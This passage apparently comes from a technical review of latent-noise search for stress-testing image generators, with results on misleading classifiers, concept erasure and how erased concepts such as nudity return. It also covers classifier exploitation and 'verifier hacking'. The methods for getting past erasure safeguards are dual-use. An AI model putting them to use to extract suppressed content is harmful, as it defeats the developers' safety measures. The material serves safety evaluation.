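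The success rates are percentages of all generated images, not of searches. For digits, the classifier mislabelled 523,273 of 1.5 million images. Once a population has converged, most of its new images closely resemble earlier ones, so these totals greatly overstate the number of separate faults.

The baseline was a local search that made the same number of attempts and restarted when it got stuck. The genetic algorithm found 28% more mislabelled digits and 36% more mislabelled objects, but its advantage varied widely between digits. It found more than twice as many mistakes as the baseline for the two digits where mistakes were rarest, with 1,698 against 720 for the digit 9 and 9,622 against 3,711 for the digit 6. For the digit 1, which had the next fewest mistakes, the totals were almost equal, at 31,555 and 29,029, so the advantage was not consistently larger where mistakes were rarer.

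The study reports that people could correctly recognise all the generated images, but doesn't describe how anyone checked so many. Its fitness function also gives good reason to doubt the claim, because an ambiguous scrawl produces a near tie as easily as a clear digit does.

Maryam and colleagues ran one genetic algorithm on several kinds of generator, with 100 starting vectors for each task, a population of 25 and up to 250 iterations. They discarded any starting vector whose image the classifier already misclassified. Two people from a pool of 364 assessors then judged whether each image the search found showed a valid object and, if so, which one. The table gives the results for the larger of two mutation settings.

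| Task | Generator | Mislabelled by the classifier | Valid according to both assessors | Also showed the requested class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| Handwritten digits | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The search appeared to mislead the classifier from nearly every starting vector, but the number of real classifier mistakes was often much smaller. With the diffusion model, only 12 of 87 apparent successes on digits were real mistakes, compared with 63 of 73 on pizza. Maryam and colleagues suggest that the version of Stable Diffusion they used, which had been trained on colour images, adapted badly to grey digits.

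On digits, the search needed an average of 27 iterations to mislead the classifier with the diffusion model and 107 with the GAN. But the diffusion model took almost a second to generate each image, while the GAN took less than a thousandth of a second. A typical search therefore took about 11 minutes with the diffusion model and two seconds with the GAN.

*EvoSeed* (Kotyan, Mao and Vargas, 2024) also tested classifiers with a diffusion model, but used CMA-ES to search the diffusion model's initial noise. The paper reports high-quality images that mislead several different classifiers. As with GLASSE, agreement between classifiers is convincing evidence of a shared weakness only if people confirm that the images show the requested object.

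### Better pictures from diffusion models

Jajal and colleagues ran the most informative experiment for anyone testing a generator. Their search could set only the initial noise and used only the finished image, which was scored for quality rather than harm.

The main comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the 200 prompts of DrawBench, which test difficult instructions such as counting and combining objects. Each method generated 240 images per prompt, in 15 steps of 16 candidates. Two of the four scores, ImageReward and HPSv2, come from models that predict which pictures people prefer. The third, CLIP, measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The fourth was the size of the picture's JPEG file, which the search tried to minimize.

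The genetic algorithm was CoSyNE, originally designed to evolve neural networks. Jajal and colleagues compared it with two evolution strategies (SNES and PGPE), random search, and a hill-climbing method that tries small changes to its best vector. The table shows averages over all prompts.

| Method | ImageReward, best image | ImageReward, median image | CLIP, best image | HPSv2, best image | Smallest file (kB) |
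|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1.41 | 0.38 | 37.1 | 0.301 | 66.9 |
| Hill climbing | 1.46 | 0.97 | 37.6 | 0.304 | 53.3 |
| CoSyNE | 1.61 | 1.38 | 38.8 | 0.310 | 39.5 |
| SNES | 1.39 | 0.78 | 38.1 | 0.300 | 71.3 |
| PGPE | 1.26 | 0.92 | 37.1 | 0.299 | 88.3 |

CoSyNE was the only evolutionary method that beat random search on all four scores. The best images from SNES and PGPE scored no higher on ImageReward than the best from random search. Both methods start close to a single random vector, so they probably need more than 15 steps to find much better vectors.

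The median column gives the score of the middle image in each method's best population. The methods differ much more on this score than on the score of the best image. A large gap is almost inevitable because CoSyNE fills its population with relatives of good images, while random search does not use what it has already found. The best image matters more to a safety tester who needs one clear example, and CoSyNE's advantage there was 0.20.

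By a rough calculation, random search would need between 1,000 and 1,500 images to reach an average of 1.61 if the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve. That is about four to six times as many as CoSyNE used. The true number may be higher, because the best ImageReward scores in the experiment levelled off near 2. It must also vary a lot between prompts.

Jajal and colleagues also tested a gradient-based method, which scored only 0.71. But it worked on one image at a time, so it produced about 15 images per prompt instead of 240. The researchers expect gradient methods to perform better given enough time for a long search.

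File size was the easiest score to change. CoSyNE reduced the smallest file from 66.9 to 39.5 kB, and PGPE reached 18.3 kB when it searched over rotations of the noise. However, many of PGPE's pictures had small files because they were plain or nearly a single colour, and they left out what the prompt described.

In a second experiment, they used 60 prompts from another collection to compare three diffusion models. These are the ImageReward results:

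| Generator | Random search, best | CoSyNE, best | Random search, median | CoSyNE, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.69 | 0.59 | 1.47 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.72 | 1.82 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| PixArt-α, few-step version | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.25 | 1.45 |

The advantage almost disappeared on a version of PixArt-α trained to produce a picture in only a few denoising steps. Random search's high score on this model can't fully explain the result, because random search scored even higher on Stable Diffusion 3, where CoSyNE still gained 0.10. Jajal and colleagues suspect that the different training makes the latent space harder to search. Another possible explanation is that models of this type often add fresh noise between steps, which would give the initial noise less control over the picture.

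In a longer search of 50 steps, or 800 images per prompt, CoSyNE stayed ahead throughout, while SNES needed more than 15 steps to overtake hill climbing. By the end, CoSyNE's images for a given prompt looked very similar to one another on both versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Searching during denoising

*Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvoSearch, which evolves partly denoised images as well as the initial noise. EvoSearch first looks for good noise vectors, using tournaments and the shrink-and-add mutation but no crossover. It then moves to later points in the denoising process, adds a little noise to the most promising partial images, and continues from there. This saves computing time because the search doesn't repeat the early steps for every candidate.

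EvoSearch requires more access than the method of Jajal and colleagues. The tester must be able to stop the denoising process, change its contents and restart it, which an interface that accepts only a prompt and an initial noise vector doesn't allow.

He et al. tested EvoSearch on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and on Flux.1-dev, a larger model with 12 billion parameters. They compared it with random search and with particle sampling, which repeatedly copies the most promising partial images and drops the others. EvoSearch scored highest at every amount of compute tested. On Flux.1-dev, the other two methods stopped improving after about 10,000 passes through the network, roughly enough to generate 200 complete images, while EvoSearch continued to improve.

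EvoSearch also appeared to keep more variety. For ten prompts, He and colleagues produced ten images with each method and measured the distance between the images' CLIP features. The average was 1.34 for EvoSearch, 0.94 for particle sampling and 0.62 for random search, and EvoSearch also had a slightly higher reward. The low figure for random search is surprising, since its images come from independent noise vectors. The test used only ten prompts, so it is weak evidence that EvoSearch avoids the loss of variety that Jajal and colleagues observed.

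He and colleagues found in plots of the latent vectors that neighbours tend to produce pictures of similar quality. An evolutionary search depends on this, because otherwise the child of a good vector would be no better than a random draw. However, the plots show scores for general quality, and a harmful detail that appears for only a few scattered vectors might not follow the same pattern.

EvoSearch also works on video models, where He and colleagues tested whether gains on one score carry over to others. On the small model Wan 1.3B, EvoSearch scored 32.8% higher than random search on the reward it was optimizing. On separate measures, the model's average rose from 46.6 to 48.7, but its score for realistic physics fell from 64.4 to 57.5. Random search lowered the physics score slightly more, to 56.1. Human judges still preferred the EvoSearch videos overall.

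*ImagerySearch*, a later method for video models, deals with prompts that combine things rarely seen together. Video models perform noticeably worse on such prompts. According to the paper, existing search methods adapt poorly to them because they use the same search space and reward for every prompt. ImagerySearch adjusts both to suit the prompt. The goal is still a better video, but the problem is closer to a safety tester's because both involve searching for outputs the generator seldom produces.

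### Harmful images as the target

None of these studies evolves latent vectors to obtain harmful images from the generator itself. Rusanovsky and colleagues came closer in their work on erased concepts, but they did not use black-box search. The case for using a genetic algorithm this way therefore depends on results with other targets.

Those results suggest that evolutionary search can work even in a large latent space. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts each image from 16,384 numbers, yet CoSyNE made clear progress with 240 images.

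These experiments are much less informative about rare outputs. Every picture has an ImageReward score and a file size, so selection can favor better candidates from the first generation. By the rough calculation above, CoSyNE's best pictures were about as good as the best of 1,000 to 1,500 random ones. An output that appears once in a million draws is much harder to find, especially if the first few hundred pictures contain no trace of it.

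Some of the classifier tests accidentally exposed faults in generators. In the digit test by Maryam and colleagues, 23 of the diffusion model's pictures were valid digits but did not pass as the digit in the prompt. A test of the generator should find pictures like these. But Maryam and colleagues had set the model to follow its prompt less closely during the search, which would make such mistakes more common, and they didn't compare the number with the number from random search.

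A direct experiment on digits would need little computing time. The search could set a generator to produce a 3 and reward any image that looks like a 7, and people could then check the results. The digit GAN in the benchmark makes an image in 0.7 milliseconds, so a million random draws would take about 12 minutes. A sample that size is enough to measure how often the mistake happens by chance, even at a rate of one in 100,000, and to see whether the genetic algorithm finds it with fewer images.

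## Can the search reach outputs the generator rarely produces?

A genetic algorithm can find an output that appears once in millions of draws if pictures score higher as they come closer to the target. If all pictures except the target get the same score, the algorithm has no advantage over random search. If no plausible latent vector produces the output, neither method will find it.

### How many images random search needs

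If the base rate p is small, the chance that n random draws all miss the target is (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so random search needs about 3/p images for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

If n random draws produce no hits, the tester can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 images without a 7, that limit is about 3 in 10,000. A genetic algorithm that fails to find a 7 gives no such limit, because its images are not independent draws from the prior and may all come from a part of the latent space that produces no 7s.

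The expected number of samples random search needs depends only on p, not on the length of the latent vector or the quality of the scores below the threshold. A genetic algorithm depends heavily on those scores.

### When the score rises towards the target

Suppose the score is the first entry of the latent vector, and the target is any picture with a score above 5. In a digit generator, this entry might control the length of the stroke at the top of a 1, so that the digit becomes a 7 once the entry passes 5. Under the prior, the entry exceeds 5 in about 2.9 of every 10 million draws, so random search needs about 10 million images for a 95% chance of a hit.

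Now consider a very simple evolutionary search. It draws 100 vectors from the prior and keeps the one with the highest score. It then makes 100 children of that vector using the safe mutation with b = 0.5, keeps the best child, and repeats. Each child's score is 0.87 times its parent's score plus 0.5 times a fresh Gaussian number. The largest of 100 fresh Gaussian numbers averages 2.5, so the expected best score s changes to

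s′ ≈ 0.87 s + 1.25.

The expected best score rises from 2.5 in the first generation to 3.4, 4.2, 4.9 and 5.5 in the next four. About 500 images are therefore enough to pass 5, while random search needs 20,000 times as many. Runs differ by about 0.4 in either direction, so nearly 90% pass 5 by the fifth generation and almost all by the sixth.

The search succeeds because it replaces one very unlikely jump with several fairly likely steps. A child of a vector that scores 4.9 has a 7% chance of scoring above 5, compared with one in 3.5 million for a fresh draw.

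The prior is the same in every direction, so the calculation applies to any score that rises steadily along one direction, with any number of latent dimensions. This may partly explain why Jajal and colleagues' genetic algorithm made progress in a space of 16,384 dimensions.

How far the search can push an entry of the latent vector depends on the mutation size b. With b = 0.1, the search takes about 12 generations to push an entry past 5. With b = 0.9, it usually stalls near 4 because each child keeps too little of its parent's gain. With b = 0.5, it can reach about 9.4, but the prior would produce an entry that large less than once in 10²⁰ draws, so an image found there is not evidence about ordinary use. Checking the vector's norm would not catch this, because an entry of 9.4 raises the squared norm in Stable Diffusion by only half a standard deviation.

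### When the score is flat

Suppose instead that the classifier gives 1 to every picture above 5 and 0 to all others. Until the first hit, all candidates tie, so selection is random. The safe mutation preserves the prior, so each child has the same chance of a hit as a fresh draw. After 500 images, the chance of success is at most about one in 7,000. The genetic algorithm may do slightly worse than random search, because closely related vectors tend to succeed or fail together.

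Most real scores probably lie between these extremes, with little variation far from the target and a clear slope near it. The search must then find the slope by chance before it can climb. The table shows how much searching this takes in the same example.

| Where the score starts to rise | Random draws past that point | Images needed to find the slope (95% chance) | Images needed to climb to 5 |
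|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | All | None | 500 |
| At 3 | 1 in 740 | 2,200 | 300 |
| At 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 95,000 | 200 |
| At 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 10 million | None |

In every case, the search uses nearly all its images to find where the score starts to rise, and needs few more to reach the target from there. A run of 5,000 images would usually succeed if the score began to rise at 3 and usually fail if it began at 4, although the target is equally rare in both cases. A tester therefore can't predict from the base rate alone whether a genetic algorithm will work.

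Classifiers often discard differences in score that the search could use. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, every picture below 0.005 scores 0.00, and converting the scores to log-odds cannot recover the lost differences. If a classifier returns only "allowed" or "forbidden", the search cannot tell which of the allowed pictures are closer to being forbidden.

Unrounded scores can also be uninformative. A digit classifier learns to separate sevens from other digits, but its training doesn't require it to rank two pictures that both look nothing like a 7. Small differences between their scores may reflect the thickness of the lines. A tester can check for this with a few hundred images by mutating some high-scoring vectors and some random ones. If the children of the high-scoring vectors score no better than the children of the random ones, selection won't help. Even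 if they score better, selection might raise scores without bringing the search closer to the target.

### Misleading slopes and scattered targets

If slanted 1s are common and score 0.3 for "7", while true 7s lie in a small region surrounded by 4s that score 0.01, the population will fill with slanted 1s, improve a little and stop. Random search isn't guided by the scores and still needs 3/p images, so a genetic algorithm can do worse here.

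Restarts help if some of them begin near the true sevens. If one run in 50 does, about 150 runs give a 95% chance of success. At 1,000 images each, that is 150,000 images, compared with the three million that random search needs when the base rate is one in a million. Jajal and colleagues argue that genetic algorithms suit scores with several peaks because the first population covers many parts of the latent space. However, this advantage lasts only while the population stays varied.

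A rare output may come from many separate regions of the latent space. A base rate of one in a million could mean one region with that probability or a thousand regions with a probability of one in a billion each. Random search needs the same number of images either way. A genetic algorithm would find one of the thousand regions easily if the score rose gradually over a wide area around each, but if the regions were tiny and had sharp edges, the search would be as hard as one with a flat score. Crossover is also less useful when the regions are scattered, since a child of two parents near different regions may be near neither.

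There is little direct evidence about the shape of these regions in real generators. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) mapped 4,000 noise vectors by how strongly the resulting pictures showed a concept that developers had tried to erase from Stable Diffusion. The map shows a few clear peaks, which would help a genetic algorithm, but they may come from how the map was made. It reduces 16,384 dimensions to two with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep near neighbours together, and then smooths the result. Random vectors with this many dimensions are all about 181 units apart, so they have no real near neighbours to preserve. A better test would measure how often small mutations of a successful vector also succeed.

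### Rare outputs and unreachable ones

The range of a generator is the set of all images it can make. A GAN with 128 latent numbers can reach only a small part of the space of possible images, because each image has thousands or millions of pixel values. Some of the images it can't reach may have been in its training data. For example, a GAN trained on all ten digits may stop drawing 7s, which is called mode dropping. The discriminator penalises images that look fake, but if the generator draws no 7s, there is no image of a 7 to penalise.

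A search for the missing 7 will return the nearest substitute, perhaps a 1 with a long top stroke. More generations will improve the substitute without producing a real 7. A related problem arises in methods that work backwards from an image to a latent vector. *GAN Inversion* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that trying to reproduce images with features the generator never learned can give unexpected results.

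A tester can't tell from the outputs alone whether a class is missing or extremely rare. If ten million random draws contain no 7, the base rate of 7s is probably below 3 in 10 million, but not necessarily zero.

The distinction is less sharp for diffusion models. Deterministic denoising approximately follows an equation that can be solved in either direction, so in theory every compressed image has a noise vector that leads to it, even if the image is unlike anything in the training data. In practice, sampling from the prior might never produce that vector.

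### Models trained to forget a concept

In concept erasure, developers fine-tune a model so that it stops producing certain unwanted pictures on request. This is a useful test case because the original model was able to make those pictures, and fine-tuning may remove the concept or only make it appear less often.

Outputs that a generator has been modified to suppress are often not very rare. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested nine ways of suppressing nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 200 prompts. They first ran each prompt with one fixed seed, then reran the prompts that had produced no nudity with 20 other seeds. Nudity appeared in 1% of these new pictures with the most effective method and 55% with the least effective. Two widely studied methods, ACE and ESD, had rates of 4% and 7%. Human reviews of 2,000 images per method closely agreed with the automated results.

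Finding failures at these rates doesn't require a genetic algorithm. By the 3/p rule, 300 random images give about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 1%, and about 43 images are enough if it is 7%. A single seed can give a fair average across many prompts. For example, ESD failed on 14.0% of images with the fixed seed and 12.75% with 20 seeds. But one seed can't show which prompts are safe. Even 20 images without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that a prompt's failure rate is below about 14%.

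Komaei Koma and colleagues also retrained some of the models, concentrating on the noise vectors that brought the concept back. With ACE, this reduced the rate from 4% to 0.5%. They acknowledge that their tests could still miss extremely rare noise vectors that trigger the concept. A guided search is more useful for models like these, where the easily found failures have been removed.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways erasure might work. It may steer the model away from a concept but leave the underlying knowledge in place, or it may make the concept itself unlikely. They tested erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects, such as churches and parachutes, and three art styles.

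One of their tests adds extra noise after every denoising step. For each prompt, they made 24 pictures with different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP scored as closest to the erased concept. A separate classifier then checked whether the concept was present. The table compares this with three other tests. In "Learned word", the researchers used 100 example pictures to train a new input word for the concept. In "Completed picture", the original model did the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model did the rest.

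| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Added noise, best of 24 | Learned word | Completed picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-X | 3.6% | 30.7% | 65.9% | 54.8% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 21.2% |

(Lu and colleagues abbreviate gradient ascent as "GA", which has nothing to do with genetic algorithms.)

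The rise from 3.6% to 30.7% for ESD-X could come from choosing among 24 pictures rather than from the added noise. If every picture independently had a 3.6% chance of showing the concept, a set of 24 would have a 59% chance of including at least one that did. The real figure would be lower because some concepts return more easily than others and CLIP does not always choose the right picture. A fair comparison would also take the best of 24 pictures made without the added noise.

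Ordinary sampling noise also explains part of the rise. Lu and colleagues report about 20% for ESD-X with two standard samplers that add fresh noise at each step, so the unusually strong noise in their own test accounts for only about the last ten percentage points.

STEREO, which searches for prompts that bring the concept back and then trains the model against them, held up much better, but a 1.1% success rate does not prove that it removed the concept. If each picture has the same chance of success and CLIP always picks a successful one when there is one, 1.1% for the best of 24 pictures corresponds to roughly one picture in 2,000. A small test could easily find no successes at that rate, but a large deployment could produce enough of them to matter.

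The completed pictures also suggest that STEREO keeps some of the relevant knowledge but rarely uses it when starting from ordinary noise. When the original model had started a picture of the erased concept, STEREO often finished it, but it almost never produced one from pure noise. The partial pictures may already have contained most of the object, but the model erased by gradient ascent finished only 3.2% of them. Both models had fallen to about 52% accuracy on unrelated concepts, so general damage doesn't explain the difference.

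None of these tests evolves the initial noise. The nearest experiment, in *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), uses gradients to search for noise in SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that can make a picture in one step. During erasure training, the researchers repeatedly searched for noise that brought back the concept being erased, then trained the model against it. They adjusted the noise to raise several scores for image quality and agreement with the prompt, with a penalty to keep it near the Gaussian shell.

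They compared this with training on the best of several random noise vectors. With an erasure method called RECELER, the concept returned in 576 of 4,000 test pictures after training on the best of 16 random vectors, but in only 65 after training on searched noise. With ACE, the counts were 515 and 206. The models trained on searched noise also had fewer updates. This suggests that the scores rise towards erased concepts, which is what a genetic algorithm needs. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured how well the noise worked for training, not how quickly each search found the concept. A genetic algorithm would also have to search without gradients.

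### Can inversion reproduce any image?

Rusanovsky and colleagues used a technique called inversion to work backwards from pictures of erased concepts to latent vectors that reproduce them. This shows that such vectors exist, but not that a search could find them. It may also be weak evidence that the model still remembers the concepts, because there is good reason to suspect that inversion can make a diffusion model reproduce almost any picture. In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) took a model trained only on dog faces and inverted pictures of human faces, churches and galaxies. The model reproduced them accurately without any change to its weights.

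When Zhu and colleagues drew noise from the prior, the model produced only dogs. The noise vectors they recovered for other subjects looked roughly Gaussian, judging by the distances and angles between them. But a simple classifier distinguished the human-face vectors from the dog vectors with 97% accuracy, and did even better with the other subjects. The human-face vectors lay in a part of the latent space that ordinary sampling doesn't reach.

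*There and Back Again* (2024) applied a common inversion method to several diffusion models and also found that neighbouring numbers in the recovered vectors were much more strongly correlated than in true Gaussian noise. A recovered vector can therefore have an ordinary norm and still be a very unusual draw.

Rusanovsky and colleagues' figures raise the same doubt. They measured how closely each reproduction matched the source picture, in decibels, where higher is better. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, the seven erased models and the original model all scored 31.41. For churches, the original model scored 28.71 and the erased models scored between 28.71 and 28.76. Erasure therefore made almost no difference to how well inversion reproduced the pictures. That could mean the concepts survived intact, or that inversion works about equally well regardless of which concepts the model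 retains.

A small test in the same paper shows that inversion has limits. The researchers cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The reproduction scored 15 decibels, compared with 26.3 for the intact picture. The likelihoods they report correspond to a noise vector norm of about 132.9 for the shuffled picture, seven standard deviations above the usual 128, and about 126.4 for the intact one, only slightly below the usual range.

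Inversion can therefore distinguish a natural picture from a scrambled one, but this is a weak test of memory. A better control would use natural pictures of something the model had certainly never learned. The dog-face experiment comes close to this, although it used a different kind of model, and inversion still succeeded.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also recovered at least ten latent vectors for each of several pictures. The vectors were far apart, which suggests that an erased picture has many possible starting points. But these can still occupy a tiny share of the prior. Random draws are a better guide to that share, and for many erasure methods they do produce the erased concept.

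Adding fresh noise during denoising may help distinguish the two explanations. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the human faces they had reproduced gradually turned into dogs, the model's normal output. Lu and colleagues found that adding noise to ESD-X brought back erased concepts. This suggests that ESD-X had only steered the model away from those concepts, leaving them within its normal output.

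### Generators that vary less with the noise

Searching the noise is useful only if changing the noise changes the picture. Several papers from 2026 report that some newer generators produce very similar pictures for the same prompt, whatever the noise. The problem is worst in few-step models, which developers usually make by distillation, training a fast student model to match a slower teacher.

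Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the average difference between ten pictures generated from the same prompt in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*. The average was 0.269 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 0.214 for its four-step distilled student. For version 3.5, it was 0.283 for the teacher and 0.236 for the student. When the teacher ran only the first step, the version 3 student's average rose to 0.312, higher than the teacher's own. The student's later steps could still produce varied pictures, but its first step had removed many of the differences between noise vectors.

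The training method that Tang and colleagues studied penalises a student model for making pictures that the teacher would be unlikely to make, but not for leaving out some of the pictures that the teacher can make. Distillation could therefore remove a rare harmful output entirely, although they did not test this.

Low variation for one prompt is different from mode dropping across the whole model. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling*, point out that a model can make realistic pictures of many subjects and still give nearly the same picture each time for a single prompt. A latent-space search usually holds the prompt fixed, so it has to deal with this low variation.

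A search can often still reach the missing variety. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, used gradients to adjust the noise for sets of four pictures so that the pictures would differ more. On SDXL-Turbo, this raised a measure of difference that the search did not optimise from 0.262 to 0.457, while choosing the four most varied pictures from 64 random ones reached 0.336. On Flux.1 [schnell], a larger model, gradients raised the measure from 0.307 to 0.446, only slightly above the 0.413 reached by choosing from random pictures.

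Shi and colleagues recovered variety while keeping the norm of each noise vector fixed, so their search stayed on the Gaussian shell. They changed only the coarse patterns in the noise, because changing the fine detail damaged the pictures more. The same restriction might help a genetic algorithm, since it would have fewer numbers to search.

Few-step generation doesn't always reduce variety this much. *TwinFlow* (2025) measured the average visual difference between pictures from two one-step versions of the Qwen-Image model. Qwen-Image-Lightning scored 0.30, while the paper's own version scored 0.50. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) treats low variety as a weakness of pretrained image generators more generally, not just distilled ones. In *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025), longer prompts gave less varied pictures across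 six seeds in every model tested, so a noise search has less variety to explore with a detailed prompt than with a short one.

Suppose the generator in the earlier example has a modest loss of variation, so that the noise has one-fifth less effect on the score while the average score stays the same. A target that was 5 standard deviations from the average is now 6.25 away, and its base rate falls from one in 3.5 million to about one in 5 billion. Random search needs 1,400 times as many images, but the evolutionary search needs only two more generations.

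That comparison assumes the score still rises smoothly. If distillation has flattened the slope or removed the target, a genetic algorithm loses its advantage as well. The weak result on few-step PixArt-α may be an example, but nobody has measured how the slope changes when a developer distils a model.

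## Does a high classifier score mean the image is harmful?

When the targeted kind of harmful image is rare, a high score usually doesn't mean the image is harmful. Suppose one image in a million is harmful, and the classifier gives a high score to every harmful image and to one in a thousand harmless ones. Out of a million random images, about 1,001 would score high and only one of those would be harmful, even though the classifier is right on about 99.9% of all images.

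The same classifier works well when failures are common. If one image in a hundred is harmful, a million images contain 10,000 harmful ones, and the classifier adds about 990 false flags, so 91% of its flags are right. To be that reliable when one image in a million is harmful, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless image in ten million. No ordinary benchmark can establish such a low rate. By the 3/n rule, a classifier that wrongly flags none of 10,000 harmless images could still have a false-flag rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would produce 300 false flags for every harmful image.

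### How selection multiplies mistakes

Those figures are for random draws. They can be much worse for a genetic algorithm, because it breeds from whichever images score well, including those the classifier has misclassified. Raising the score this way is called classifier exploitation, and it happens even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

Suppose a generator draws a 7 once in a million images, and once in a thousand it draws a smudge that the classifier mistakes for a 7. A random sample of 100 images has about a 10% chance of containing any of these smudges. A genetic algorithm will probably find a smudge long before a 7. Selection then fills the population with the smudge's descendants, and the run may end with 90 smudges out of 100 images, all with high scores.

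Even a mostly accurate classifier can mislead a search. In the earlier example, a picture is a 7 if one entry of its latent vector is above 5. Suppose the classifier's score is that entry plus an error equal to half of another, unrelated entry. Pictures with high scores tend to have high values for both entries, and the error makes up a fifth of the score on average. Among pictures with a score of exactly 5, the first entry averages 4, and about 1% are 7s. Among pictures with a score of exactly 7, the first entry averages 5.6, and 91% are 7s.

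In this example, the tester can fix the problem by requiring a higher score, but only because large errors are rarer than large true values. If some pictures can get a nearly perfect score without resembling the target, a higher threshold doesn't remove them.

Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, searched for latent vectors whose pictures would pass as a chosen kind of object. Some of the pictures were unintelligible to people, yet two classifiers, one of them built to withstand distorted images, gave them high scores for the chosen class. One picture contained a white texture with black spots, which is typical of Dalmatians.

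### A search that people checked

Liu and colleagues mostly study the opposite failure, in which the requested object is missing. Their system, SAGE, starts from a prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and searches for a latent vector that produces a picture without a cat. It uses gradients, so it needs the generator's weights.

SAGE starts from a random latent vector and changes each number in it by at most 1, over up to 500 steps. Denoising has so many steps that the gradient nearly vanishes before it reaches the initial noise, so SAGE approximates the gradient using a shortcut from the initial noise to a later denoising step. It removes the shortcut before generating the final image.

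The researchers used 20 common objects and repeated each experiment 512 times. Three people from a pool of seven rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its prompt, and an average below 3 counted as a failure by the generator. The table compares SAGE with a standard gradient search. The last column gives the share of successful latent vectors that were unlikely to have come from the prior.

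| Generator | Method | Success according to classifiers | Success according to people | Implausible latent vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Standard gradient search | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd | Standard gradient search | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 100% | 88.9% | 8.6% |
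| StyleGAN-XL | SAGE | 100% | 85.0% | 7.4% |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed only about one in five of the standard search's apparent successes. Three-quarters of its successful vectors were also implausible, which leaves 3.1% of searches with a real failure from a plausible vector. The same calculation gives about 70% for SAGE. (The main test of plausibility rejects about 5% of genuine random draws, so some of SAGE's 12.7% may be false alarms.)

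Much of SAGE's accuracy comes from its scoring, which adds up the scores of several models, including an object detector and a classifier designed for corrupted images. These models still made many mistakes when a picture's style changed drastically because they relied too heavily on texture, so Liu and colleagues trained another classifier on pictures reduced to their outlines. In a test with 40 repeats, adding it raised the number of searches that found real failures from 13 (32.5%) to 31 (77.5%).

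Classifiers can undercount failures as well as overcount them. SAGE also searches for prompts, building each one word by word from a language model's suggestions and testing the finished prompt on 100 random latent vectors. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this search succeeded 55.3% of the time according to the classifiers and 59.8% according to people. The classifiers checked only whether the object was present, while people also noticed when the picture got an action or a viewpoint wrong.

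These figures apply to harmful images only by analogy. A false hit in a search for missing cats is a picture with a cat that the classifier fails to recognise, whereas in a search for violence it is a harmless picture that the classifier labels violent. Missing objects were also fairly common. For five objects that Liu and colleagues picked because they failed easily, 2.7% of random pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 did not show the object. A target that appeared once in a million images would be much harder to find, and false hits would probably make up a larger share of the results.

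### Verifier hacking

Researchers who search for better pictures have the same problem. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it "verifier hacking" in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. The verifier is the model that scores the pictures. They generated 96 pictures per prompt with Flux.1-dev, chose the best by one score, and then checked that picture with other scores.

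Selecting images by an aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches the prompt, from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting by CLIP score raised it to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. Both drops were small, and an AI model that gave each image an overall grade preferred the selected images in both cases. Ma and colleagues point out that their search only selects from images the generator can already make, so the quality of individual images doesn't collapse.

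Classifier error may be a bigger problem in a search for harmful images than in a search for aesthetic ones. A higher aesthetic score usually reflects a real improvement, because every picture has some aesthetic quality. But most pictures have no harmful content, so differences in their harm scores may be mostly error.

Ma and colleagues found that random search picked up the verifier's biases faster than searches that stayed close to a starting vector. They attribute this to random search covering the whole latent space. But the local searches also raised the scores less, so they may have shown less verifier hacking partly because they made less progress.

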